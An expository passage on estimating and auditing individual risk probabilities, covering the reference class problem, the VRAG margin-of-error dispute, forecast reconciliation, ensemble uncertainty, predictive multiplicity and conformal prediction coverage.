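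The sceptic's argument applies differently to each meaning of probability. Data can refute a group rate, but the rate doesn't describe one person alone. A propensity would, but it can't be measured from a single outcome. A personal probability is the forecaster's judgement, and other people can check the forecaster's record.

### One person in several groups

Suppose a parole board is considering a 45-year-old man with two convictions for violence. Among the men it released, 15% of those over 40 committed another violent offence within two years, as did 40% of those with two such convictions and 28% of those in both groups. He belongs to all three groups, and all three rates are correct. Adding his job, health and family would produce more groups and rates, until he was the only man left in the group.

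This is the reference class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. The paper criticises writers on algorithmic fairness who infer a person's probability from a fact about that person's group without arguing for that step.

The narrowest group isn't always the obvious choice either. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. One estimate of his risk of failing is his failure rate in other subjects, which leaves out the difficulty of the exam. Another is the failure rate of other students in statistics, which leaves out Karl's ability. A forecaster with both sets of records should combine the two factors, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how.

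Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a method that reduces a situation to selected features and turns those into a number. So two doctors who classify a patient differently are using different methods, and there is no hidden true probability that either has got wrong. The probabilities are useful if, across cases whose outcomes matter equally to the decision-maker, they add up to the number of events that happen. If a clinic's probabilities for 200 patients add up to 60 and 60 of them have the condition, the clinic can predict the overall results of its policy without knowing which patients they are. This gives the clinic a good reason to use the method, but it gives a single patient less reason to accept her number, because she has only one case to care about.

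### The dispute over individual margins of error

Courts and psychiatrists use scoring tools to estimate the risk that an offender will be violent again. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) ask how precisely tools built from group data can estimate an individual's risk. In an earlier paper that year, they calculated margins of error for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) had reoffended. The 95% interval for the group was 27% to 44%. For an individual in the group, they gave an interval of 3% to 91% and concluded that such results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

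Both intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a sample. The group interval uses 35% with a sample size of 116, and the individual interval uses the same 35% with a sample size of 1.

Imrey and Dawid reply that the second calculation has no statistical meaning, because the proportion of reoffenders in a sample of one person can only be 0 or 1, not 0.35. Even with a real outcome, the formula is unreliable for a sample that small. It gives roughly 0% to 79% if the person doesn't reoffend and 21% to 100% if he does, so if his true risk is 20%, the "95%" interval contains it only 80% of the time. Most importantly, the formula estimates the group's rate whatever the sample size. An interval for one offender's own risk would need repeated outcomes from him, or assumptions about how risk varies within the group.

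Hart, Michie and Cooke explained their method with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. A quarter of the deck is diamonds, so the player's chance of winning is known to be exactly 75%. For a single deal, however, their method gives an interval of 12% to 99%. The interval misrepresents uncertainty about the result of the deal as uncertainty about the probability.

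In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) tried again to calculate intervals for individual risk, this time using logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities, on data from 90 sex offenders. Imrey and Dawid accept these intervals as valid only for the average risk among people with the same score. The intervals were wide because the data included only 16 reoffenders, and more data would narrow them. For the VRAG, a regression that used the trend across all nine categories narrowed the interval for the fifth category to 27–35%.

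The critics were right that a group rate can't show what one man will do, and that tools built on small samples give imprecise rates, but they did not show that his risk lies between 3% and 91%. Imrey and Dawid call the 35% figure an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate among people who share his recorded characteristics, and they expect the true risks of people in the category to vary around it. They also note that if courts required tight intervals for individuals, they would have to give up every form of risk assessment, including clinicians' judgement.

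### Using disagreement as evidence

Dawid takes a more constructive approach, working from individual probabilities to what they imply for groups. A good forecaster's average forecast should match the observed frequency in any subset of cases that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and pass every such test, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit. This still doesn't settle any one person's probability, because a forecaster could change a finite number of forecasts and still pass.

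*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a version that works with limited data. Suppose model A gives a woman a 20% probability of a condition and model B gives her 60%. The parties take 10,000 people with known outcomes, whose data neither model was fitted to. They decide to count a gap of more than 5 percentage points as a disagreement, and to tolerate disagreement about fewer than 1% of people.

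First, they take the people on whom the models disagree and split them into those A rates lower than B does and those A rates higher, so that opposite errors can't cancel out. Suppose the first group has 1,000 people, including the woman, and the second has none. If A gives each person 20% and B gives each 60%, A implies that 200 of them have the condition and B implies 600. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model must be off by 20 points or more.

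In fact, 500 have it. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 16, so the data refute both models. The procedure corrects the larger error first, adding 30 points to A's probability for everyone in the group. This lowers A's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the squared error, or 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The models still disagree about the woman, at 50% and 60%, so the next round lowers B's figure to 50%.

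With real models, the group they disagree about changes from round to round. The process must end, for the same reason as in multicalibration. The amount of data that suffices doesn't depend on how complex the models are, but it grows steeply as the parties tolerate less disagreement. Reducing the share of people whose predictions are in dispute from 10% to 1% multiplies that amount by about 1,000.

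Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five public datasets, including COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. They built pairs of models that had similar accuracy but made different predictions. After a few corrections, the models in each pair gave almost identical predictions. They also found that if one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, reconciling it with other models improves their accuracy for that group. Simple averaging does not guarantee this improvement.

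The models might still disagree about the woman, as they do about fewer than 1% of people. Roth and colleagues suggest that because such cases are rare, an institution could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

### Agreeing and still being wrong

She could also object that both models now give her a 50% probability and both are wrong. Perhaps 500 of the 1,000 people were certain to have the condition and the other 500 were certain not to, in which case 50% is wrong for all of them. Roth and colleagues concede that their procedure guarantees only that the models agree, not that they are correct. Her own probability could even have been 20% all along, since the data refuted a model that gave 20% to all 1,000 people.

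Because of this objection, no one can claim to have found her true probability, but some estimates are still better than others. If someone can tell the two halves of the group apart, a model that uses the difference will predict better on new cases, and its estimates should replace the 50%.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this standard precise. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, some with real outcomes and some with outcomes simulated from a model's probabilities. If the model gives a patient 30%, her simulated outcome is positive with a probability of 30%. A model is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if, for every test *T* in the set,

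|Pr(*T* flags a real file) − Pr(*T* flags a simulated file)| ≤ ε.

A test might flag a file if the patient is in the group of 1,000 and has the condition. It flags 5% of the real files. When outcomes are simulated from the original models, it flags 2% of files for A and 6% for B, so both models fail if ε is half a percentage point. After reconciliation, it flags 5% for each, and both pass. To refute the 50% probability, the woman would need a test that uses the information in patients' files to separate patients with the condition from patients without it.

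The standard becomes more demanding as the board gets more access. With only the files and outcomes, the board can check average predictions within groups. If it also sees the predictions, passing its tests is closely equivalent to multicalibration. With more access, it can query the model about patients it chooses, and with full access, it can read the code. Dwork and colleagues show that queries allow much stronger tests for the same computing effort, and argue that auditors of risk tools used in courts should at least be able to query those tools.

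Ordinary calibration fits the same scheme. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that someone who sees only the stated probabilities and outcomes can't tell a calibrated model from the best possible one. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a practical version that can search for flaws nobody specified in advance, by training a second classifier on held-out cases to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

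Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every feasible test and still be wrong, because some patterns in the outcomes may be too complex to find with realistic computing power.

Researchers also disagree about whether these methods address the reference class problem at all. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) objects that work of this kind assumes a distribution that already contains true probabilities, and so fixes in advance how detailed each person's description is. Roth and colleagues answer that if a description leaves out something crucial, we can add it, and that their guarantees hold even if it records every molecule in a person's body. The procedure therefore works with any description, but this leaves open which one to use, and the woman's probability may change with each one.

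### What the affected person can still challenge

She can challenge the inputs, such as a mistyped neck measurement, without settling any of this. She can also challenge the group used for comparison. Dawid suggests that a statute could specify which characteristics a risk tool should consider, because forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to validate than those based on everything known about a person. Someone could then appeal on the grounds that the tool left out relevant information about him, but he would need a good argument. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable model", which comes with a set of test data. Anyone may propose a group, and if it is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model must be changed. A group containing only the complainant would be too small, so she needs to find others in her position whose outcomes are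 known.

The third target is the method's record on similar cases. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who estimates the risk posed by Cain, a prisoner up for parole. Cain is justified in discounting the estimate if the forecaster's past probabilities don't match what happened, but it deserves limited confidence if they do. Distribution shift can make even a good record misleading, and Imrey and Dawid warn that a tool's estimates can become outdated as rates of violence change.

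Finally, she can accept the probability but dispute the threshold. A man in the VRAG's fifth category might agree that 35% of people with similar scores reoffend, but argue that a 35% risk is too low to justify detaining him. Data on reoffending can't settle that argument, because the answer depends on how many harmless people a society is willing to detain to prevent one violent act.

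## Disagreement among models fitted to the same data

In the reconciliation example, two parties' models gave the same woman estimates of 20% and 60%. A single developer can produce similar conflicts by fitting many models to one dataset. Researchers call such a set of models an ensemble, and treat disagreement among its members as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If small chance differences in the data or training can move a patient's estimate from 20% to 60%, she has reason to doubt it before anyone knows her outcome.

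Bootstrapping is one way to get many models. A developer with 500 patient records draws 500 from them at random with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all, then repeats every model-building step on the new sample. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, recommend doing this at least 200 times and recording how much each patient's estimate varies. To make a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same neural network several times on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

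Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution, which gives every possible setting of the model's parameters a weight before any data arrive. They multiply each weight by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data, then rescale the weights to add up to one. The result is the posterior distribution, and models drawn from it form an ensemble. Bhatt and colleagues explain that nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so developers use approximations.

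These methods don't all capture the same uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that bootstrapping and Bayesian methods produce the same amount of disagreement once there are enough data, provided the model can represent the true relationship. A deep ensemble leaves out the effect of having drawn a different sample. To measure this effect, they trained a deep ensemble on each of many bootstrapped datasets. With 50,000 everyday photographs, resampling the data contributed only about 11% as much disagreement as changing the seeds. With 900 images of skin lesions, it contributed 66% as much. An auditor who receives an ensemble's spread therefore needs to know what the developer varied, especially if the dataset was small.

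### One patient, many risks

A model can perform well overall while its estimates for individuals are very unstable. Riley, Pate and colleagues predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight predictors, using 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died. Across 500 models fitted to bootstrap samples, a patient whose original estimate was 20% received estimates from 15% to 25%. When they repeated this with a random 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died, the estimates for a patient at 20% ranged from about 0% to 80%. The model fitted to 500 patients still had a c-statistic (the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived) of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of the model fitted to all the patients.

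This instability shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The average gap between a patient's original and bootstrapped estimates was 2.3 percentage points with 500 patients and 0.28 points with 40,830. The gap was about eight times smaller with 82 times as much data, close to the ninefold reduction expected if such errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

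In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated a population in which they knew each person's true risk, which real data don't reveal. They fitted 1,000 models, each to a different sample of 100 people. The true rate in the population was 50%, and for 95% of the models the average estimate was between about 42% and 58%. But one person with a true risk of about 50% received estimates ranging from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 people per sample, estimates for someone with that risk could be off by about 10 percentage points.

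As with a stated interval, instability matters most when it can change the decision. In the 500-patient example, some patients originally estimated at 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below a 10% treatment threshold under another model.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An ensemble's average doesn't show whether its models agree. Suppose two ensembles both give a case an average probability of 50%. Every model in the first gives 50%, while half the models in the second give 5% and half give 95%.

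The usual way to tell them apart uses entropy, which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome in bits:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If *p*₁, …, *p*<sub>M</sub> are the probabilities from *M* models and *p̄* is their average, then

H(*p̄*) = average of H(*p*<sub>m</sub>) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder, the mutual information, estimates the epistemic part. It is the average drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning which model is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this the standard split for choosing which data to label next, deciding when to abstain and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

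Both ensembles have a total entropy of 1 bit. In the unanimous ensemble, each model's entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the models, is zero. In the split ensemble, each model's entropy is 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the difference with a model that gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, in which case a better model wouldn't help and the doctor needs another kind of test. Or the model may not have learned to recognize an answer that a specialist could see clearly in the same image.

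### Risky or unknown

Consider again the cautious lender who refused a small group because the lower end of the 95% interval for its repayment rate was below 85%, and add a large group that repays less often:

| Group | Repaid | Observed rate | Lower end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 88.7% | Approve |
| B | 45 of 50 | 90% | 81.7% | Refuse |
| C | 1,660 of 2,000 | 83% | 81.4% | Refuse |

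Groups B and C have almost the same lower end, so a lender who sees only that number treats them alike. But group C is risky, while the lender has too few records to tell whether group B is. If B's members keep repaying at 90%, the group will pass the test once the lender has 139 records. That would take 89 more loans, of which about nine would default. More loans to group C would only confirm that its repayment rate is about 83%.

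Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, simulated this uncertainty bias with datasets of 500 people, each with a 95% chance of repaying. They approved applicants if the lower end of the interval for that chance was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none whenever they made up less than 30% of the population. Goodman and Flaxman add that the bias can grow over time, because a lender keeps learning about the groups it already lends to. A group that gets no loans produces no repayment records, so its interval never narrows.

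The lender would not have noticed the problem from mutual information alone. Jain and Bates show that, with plenty of data, mutual information is approximately the variance of the estimated probability divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), before conversion to bits. For group B, it is about 0.014 bits, compared with 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Even this small amount could change the decision, because the interval crosses the lender's threshold. A lender should therefore check whether the plausible values lead to different decisions, as well as how much they vary.

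### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Gray's objection to using a single probability for missing information is clearest for a group with no records. A lender who starts by treating all repayment rates as equally likely would give each member of that group a 50% chance of repaying, the same as in a group where 1,000 of 2,000 borrowers had repaid. With interval probabilities, the group with no records gets [0%, 100%] and the well-documented one gets about [48%, 52%]. The lender can approve an applicant if the whole interval is above the threshold, refuse if it is all below, and otherwise report that there is too little data to decide.

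Gray would extend this to inputs. A patient may know only that a cough has lasted "at least three weeks but no more than two months", while the software requires an exact number of weeks. Software that accepted the range could calculate a result for each end of it and show whether the difference affects the advice.

A Bayesian can reply that one group's posterior distribution is wide and the other's is narrow. This difference is lost only if someone reduces each distribution to its average. The reply answers most of the objection, but treating all rates as equally likely still implies a 15% chance that the unknown group's rate is above 85%, and the lender has no evidence for that figure. Imprecise probability avoids choosing one prior by using a set of priors and reporting the range of results.

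However, such ranges don't show how many models give each value. The split ensemble has a range of [5%, 95%], and so does an ensemble in which 99 models give 5% and one gives 95%. A provider could also make almost any interval uninformative by including a few models with extreme predictions.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Several models are often about equally accurate but decide some cases differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it by comparing a baseline model with every competitor whose error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most a small amount ε. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

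Their smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, and four models. Each model misclassifies everyone in a different group and no one else, so all four are 75% accurate. Switching from any model to another changes 50 decisions, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's decision depends on which model the developer picks.

Marx and colleagues examined COMPAS data on 5,380 people, using simple scoring models to predict rearrest. The best model was wrong about 33% of the time. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that would reverse the best model's decision. For 44% of people, they found one whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. One model within that margin changed 17% of decisions. Across eight datasets, the share of decisions that at least one model within that margin would reverse ranged from 4% to 53%.

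A quick check can miss much of the disagreement among models. A comparison of 1,100 models from a standard fitting package, without a systematic search, found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Disagreement in an ensemble therefore shows that multiplicity exists, but a lack of disagreement doesn't rule it out. Discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline model's error rate plus ε, the extra error allowed in a competing model. If the baseline's error rate is 5% and ε is one percentage point, switching to a competing model could change at most 11% of decisions.

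For an affected person, ambiguity supplies an argument for appeal: an equally good model would have decided in her favour. But it's a weak argument if only one model in a thousand would have done so. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, take account of how common the disagreement is. They fit *B* bootstrapped models, count the *B*₀ that decide "no" and the *B*₁ that decide "yes", and calculate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree:

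self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Self-consistency is the chance that two models picked at random from the set make the same prediction about a person. If 100 models split 90 to 10, it is 1 − 1,800/9,900, or about 0.82. An even split gives about 0.49, and full agreement gives 1. With 101 random forest models, about half the people in the COMPAS dataset had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so either prediction was about equally likely, depending on which model was used.

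Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models disagree more on cases they get wrong. On a dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, individual models were wrong 17% of the time. The researchers set aside cases with a self-consistency below 0.75, meaning that fewer than about 86 in 100 models agreed. The ensemble was wrong on about 8% of the remaining cases, while the error rate among those set aside was close to 40%, so disagreement was a useful guide to which decisions in this dataset to review.

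The choice of measure can affect conclusions about fairness. In data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. Cooper and colleagues found almost no racial difference in self-consistency in COMPAS. Both results can be true because the studies used different models and outcomes, and because ambiguity counts a person if any competing model changes their prediction, while self-consistency depends on how often models disagree. An auditor who reports only one measure could mislead readers.

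Both measures look only at final decisions. If the threshold is 50% and the models' estimates all lie between 49% and 51%, self-consistency may be close to 0.5 even though the models nearly agree. If the estimates range from 51% to 99%, self-consistency is 1 even though the models disagree widely about the risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

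### Choosing cases for review

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine the ensemble's average with a test of how sensitive each model is to small changes in the input. Their score is

|average probability − ½| − average change in probability under small changes to the input

Suppose ten models give an average probability of 80%, and slight changes to the input change each model's probability by 8 percentage points on average. The score is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. If the threshold is 0.25, the system sends the case to a person. The score subtracts the 0.08 because models can agree about a case while all being close to changing their answers.

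Tests of the score covered four tasks, two involving text and two involving records about people. Each combination of task and model type used 100 versions of a language model trained with different seeds, all with error rates within three points of the best. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score failed to flag about 40% of the wrong answers with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models, although larger ensembles also sent more correct answers for review.

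The procedure for setting the threshold lets the system refer a share of cases equal to its error rate plus 15 points, which is up to about 32% on the sentence task. Referring 32% of cases at random would miss about 68% of errors, so the system's miss rate of 15% is a large improvement. However, Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare their score with every other rule for flagging cases, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the sensitivity test and how much from averaging the models.

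They also prove that small ensembles tend to reproduce the full set's high scores, but the guarantee is loose. If every model is within 5 points of the average and the score is allowed to fall by 0.01, one term of their formula requires more than 700 models to bring the chance of failure below 5%. Their experiments are better evidence that ten models are often enough.

The score doesn't separate risky cases from unknown ones. An ensemble whose models all predict 50% and one whose models disagree but average 50% both score no higher than zero, so the system refers both cases to a reviewer. That may be right, but the reviewer can't tell from the score whether to order a new test or look more carefully at the existing evidence.

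### Does the split measure ignorance?

Critics of the entropy split question whether its epistemic part measures lack of knowledge. The table compares the first two ensembles with a third, whose models' predictions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as they might be if the data contained no information about the case.

| Ensemble | Average entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Variance among models |
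|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model gives 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half give 5%, half give 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Evenly spread, 0% to 100% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

Mutual information is lower for the evenly spread ensemble than for the split one, and the formula counts most of the evenly spread ensemble's uncertainty as chance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this failure to peak under complete ignorance among the measure's faults. The same spread also gives higher mutual information near 0% or 100%. Models divided between 5% and 15% have 0.021 bits, compared with 0.007 for models divided between 45% and 55%.

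The paper prefers the variance of the models' probabilities, which it describes as free of these faults. Variance does treat the last two cases alike. But if complete ignorance means an even spread, variance has the other fault, because it also ranks the evenly spread ensemble below the split one.

Defenders can reply that mutual information measures only how much we would learn about the outcome by finding out which model was right. That knowledge would almost settle the outcome in the split ensemble, but would often leave it in doubt in the evenly spread one, where the right model might well give about 50%. Jain and Bates similarly defend the greater weight near 0% and 100%, where outcomes are nearly certain and more knowledge could remove most of the doubt. Mutual information is therefore a sensible guide to how much doubt more data could remove, but a poor measure of how little anyone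 knows now.

Researchers haven't agreed on a single replacement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists several quantities that have been proposed as "epistemic" uncertainty. One is the reverse mutual information in the table, which measures the distance from the average to each model instead of from each model to the average. For the split ensemble, it is 1.20 bits, compared with 0.71 for the mutual information. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a provider's report of "epistemic uncertainty" if it doesn't give the formula.

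A more practical criticism is that the estimates may fail where people need them. Medical and credit outcomes usually involve more than a trivial amount of chance, and *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of mutual information perform almost at random on such outcomes.

### Testing the split with second labels

To avoid training an ensemble, some systems train one network to output a distribution of probabilities. The spread of that distribution is supposed to show how much the network has yet to learn. But each case has only one outcome, and such data can't show whether the spread is right, just as they couldn't distinguish Imrey and Dawid's two populations of offenders. Training on them therefore gives the network no direct evidence about which spread to output.

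Ahdritz and colleagues solve this problem for cases that people can label more than once. Suppose a system gives 200 X-rays an average 50% probability of a "cast" reading, and two doctors independently read each one. If every image has a 50% chance of a "cast" reading, the doctors will disagree on about 100. If half the images have a 5% chance and half a 95% chance, the doctors will disagree on about 19. The auditor can compare the actual number of disagreements with the number implied by the ensemble's probabilities.

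This test relies on a standard called higher-order calibration. A system may report the same mix of probabilities, such as half 5% and half 95%, for many cases. It is higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities across all those cases have the same mix. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average for those cases, regardless of the population or how the developer built the system. Two labels per case are enough to check the variance-based version of the split. Recovering the whole mix takes more labels, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels per case.

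The guarantee holds on average over cases that the system treats alike, so it doesn't establish how uncertain the reading of a single X-ray is. The labels also have to be independent. Two doctors with the same training may make the same mistake, and their agreement would make an ambiguous image look clear. Outcomes that happen only once, such as death within 30 days, have no second label.

An auditor with the training data can also refit the models on a random half of it. Jain and Bates show that mutual information should be inversely proportional to the number of records, so halving the data should roughly double it. If the mutual information barely changes, the disagreement probably comes from something other than a shortage of data, such as the random seeds. Their result depends on the model being able to represent the true relationship, which is doubtful for neural networks.

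### Agreement on a wrong answer

Models fitted to the same records can all be wrong in the same way. The COMPAS data record rearrests, so if the police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same behaviour, every model will tend to overstate how often people there reoffend. Bhatt and colleagues mention another cause, using a linear model for a relationship that isn't linear. A hundred refitted linear models may agree closely even though they all miss the curve.

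Developers can also create agreement deliberately. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a training method that makes a single model's predictions more stable. This could be an improvement for patients, but stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that predicted the base rate for every patient would also be very stable.

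Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence against a decision than agreement is for it. An auditor can check how reliable agreement is by taking the cases in a reference set on which nearly all the models agree and counting how many they get wrong. In Cooper and colleagues' income data, about one in 12 of the decisions that passed the self-consistency test was wrong. Fitting other kinds of model to the same records may expose a badly chosen formula, but finding an error in the records themselves requires data from another source, such as a survey of offences that didn't lead to arrest.

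## Prediction sets and intervals with a guaranteed error rate

An ensemble's spread doesn't show how often its models will all be wrong together. With conformal prediction, the provider chooses an error rate in advance. The method then turns any model's output into a prediction set, which is a list of labels instead of a single one, or into an interval if the answer is a number. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer, so a 10% error rate means 90% coverage. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s.

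### Building a set from 99 cases

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and gives each a probability of being normal, showing pneumonia or showing tuberculosis. The provider has 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that it did not use to train the model. In split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, these are the calibration cases. The provider then follows four steps:

1. Choose a score for how strange a label looks for a given case. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
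2. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration case. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* cases and an error rate of α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new X-ray, return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. A patient with probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3% gets one label, and a patient with 50%, 30% and 20% gets all three.

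For a numerical answer, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the outcome. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg.

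If the new patient doesn't differ systematically from the 99 calibration patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all their scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% probability of being in the first 90 places, which means it is no higher than the cut-off. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because this reasoning doesn't depend on the model's quality.

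The guarantee's main assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the data. Random draws from a single population satisfy this assumption, but it probably fails if the calibration cases come from a specialist hospital and the new case comes from a family doctor's surgery. It probably also fails if a lender calibrates on repayment records, which cover only funded loans, and then applies the method to all applicants. The lender therefore has no guarantee for the people it refuses.

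### Counting how often the set is right

A prediction set either contains a patient's diagnosis or doesn't, so it can be checked against a single outcome, unlike a predicted probability of 30%. An auditor can therefore run the system on a reference set and measure its coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true diagnosis, without seeing the model, its scores or the calibration data. With 900 cases, the measured coverage will be within about 2 percentage points of the system's true coverage 95% of the time. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

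The true coverage depends on which calibration cases the provider happened to draw. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk showed that if no scores tie, coverage follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*) distribution, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, 95% of calibrations give a true coverage between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes 1,000 cases as enough for most purposes.

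In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that the usual guarantee holds on average over fresh calibration samples, whereas a hospital calibrates once and then uses the result on many patients. They calibrated a classifier of colon tissue images many times with a 90% coverage target. With 10 cases per calibration, 19% of the calibrated systems had coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, the problem largely disappeared.

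An auditor who finds 85% coverage in a large reference set knows that the system misses its target, but can't conclude from this that the provider cheated. About 6% of honest calibrations with 99 cases fall below 85%, and practically none with 1,000 do, so the auditor needs to know how many cases the provider used. A provider can also allow for bad luck by choosing a stricter cut-off. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives a true coverage of at least 90% in about 97% of calibrations, but makes the sets larger. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a correction of this kind for systems that are calibrated once and then reused. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses a related problem for auditors, which is that two analysts with different calibration samples get different cut-offs. Its method makes them agree on the system to deploy, but it requires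 more data and also produces larger sets.

A worthless system can pass a check of overall coverage. A provider could return every possible label for a random 90% of patients and an empty set for the rest, and coverage would be exactly 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about scores that are random noise, and advise also checking the size of the sets and the coverage at each size. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a list of every diagnosis, which always includes the right one, and the other 500 get a single diagnosis, which is right for 400 of them. Coverage is 90%, but a doctor who takes a single diagnosis to be 90% certain is overconfident, because one in five is wrong. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the relation between coverage guarantees and decision-makers' goals "murky".

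### Who gets the errors

Coverage can be 90% overall but 95% for four fifths of people and 70% for the rest, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. With the same group sizes, it could even be 100% and 50%. Coverage can also differ between diagnoses. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, standard conformal prediction on 4,900 chest X-rays had 90.0% coverage overall, with 84.2% for one class of image and 92.0% for the other.

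Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers, such as proteins in the brain and scores on memory tests, in two cohorts of 400 and 658 people. Before looking at coverage, they chose a high-risk group for each of nine attributes. In 57 of 68 checks, standard methods' coverage was below target for the high-risk group, although overall coverage was on target. With a 90% target and a single cut-off for everybody, one of their forecasting models covered 90.6% of men's visits but 82.5% of visits by people in the study's highest band of dementia ratings. The 82.5% comes from only 40 visits, so chance could explain much of the gap. Better evidence comes from the average for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of disease, which was 6.1 points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). Groups defined by sex, age, education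 or race were on target on average, but coverage for people aged 80 or over was about 5 points too low.

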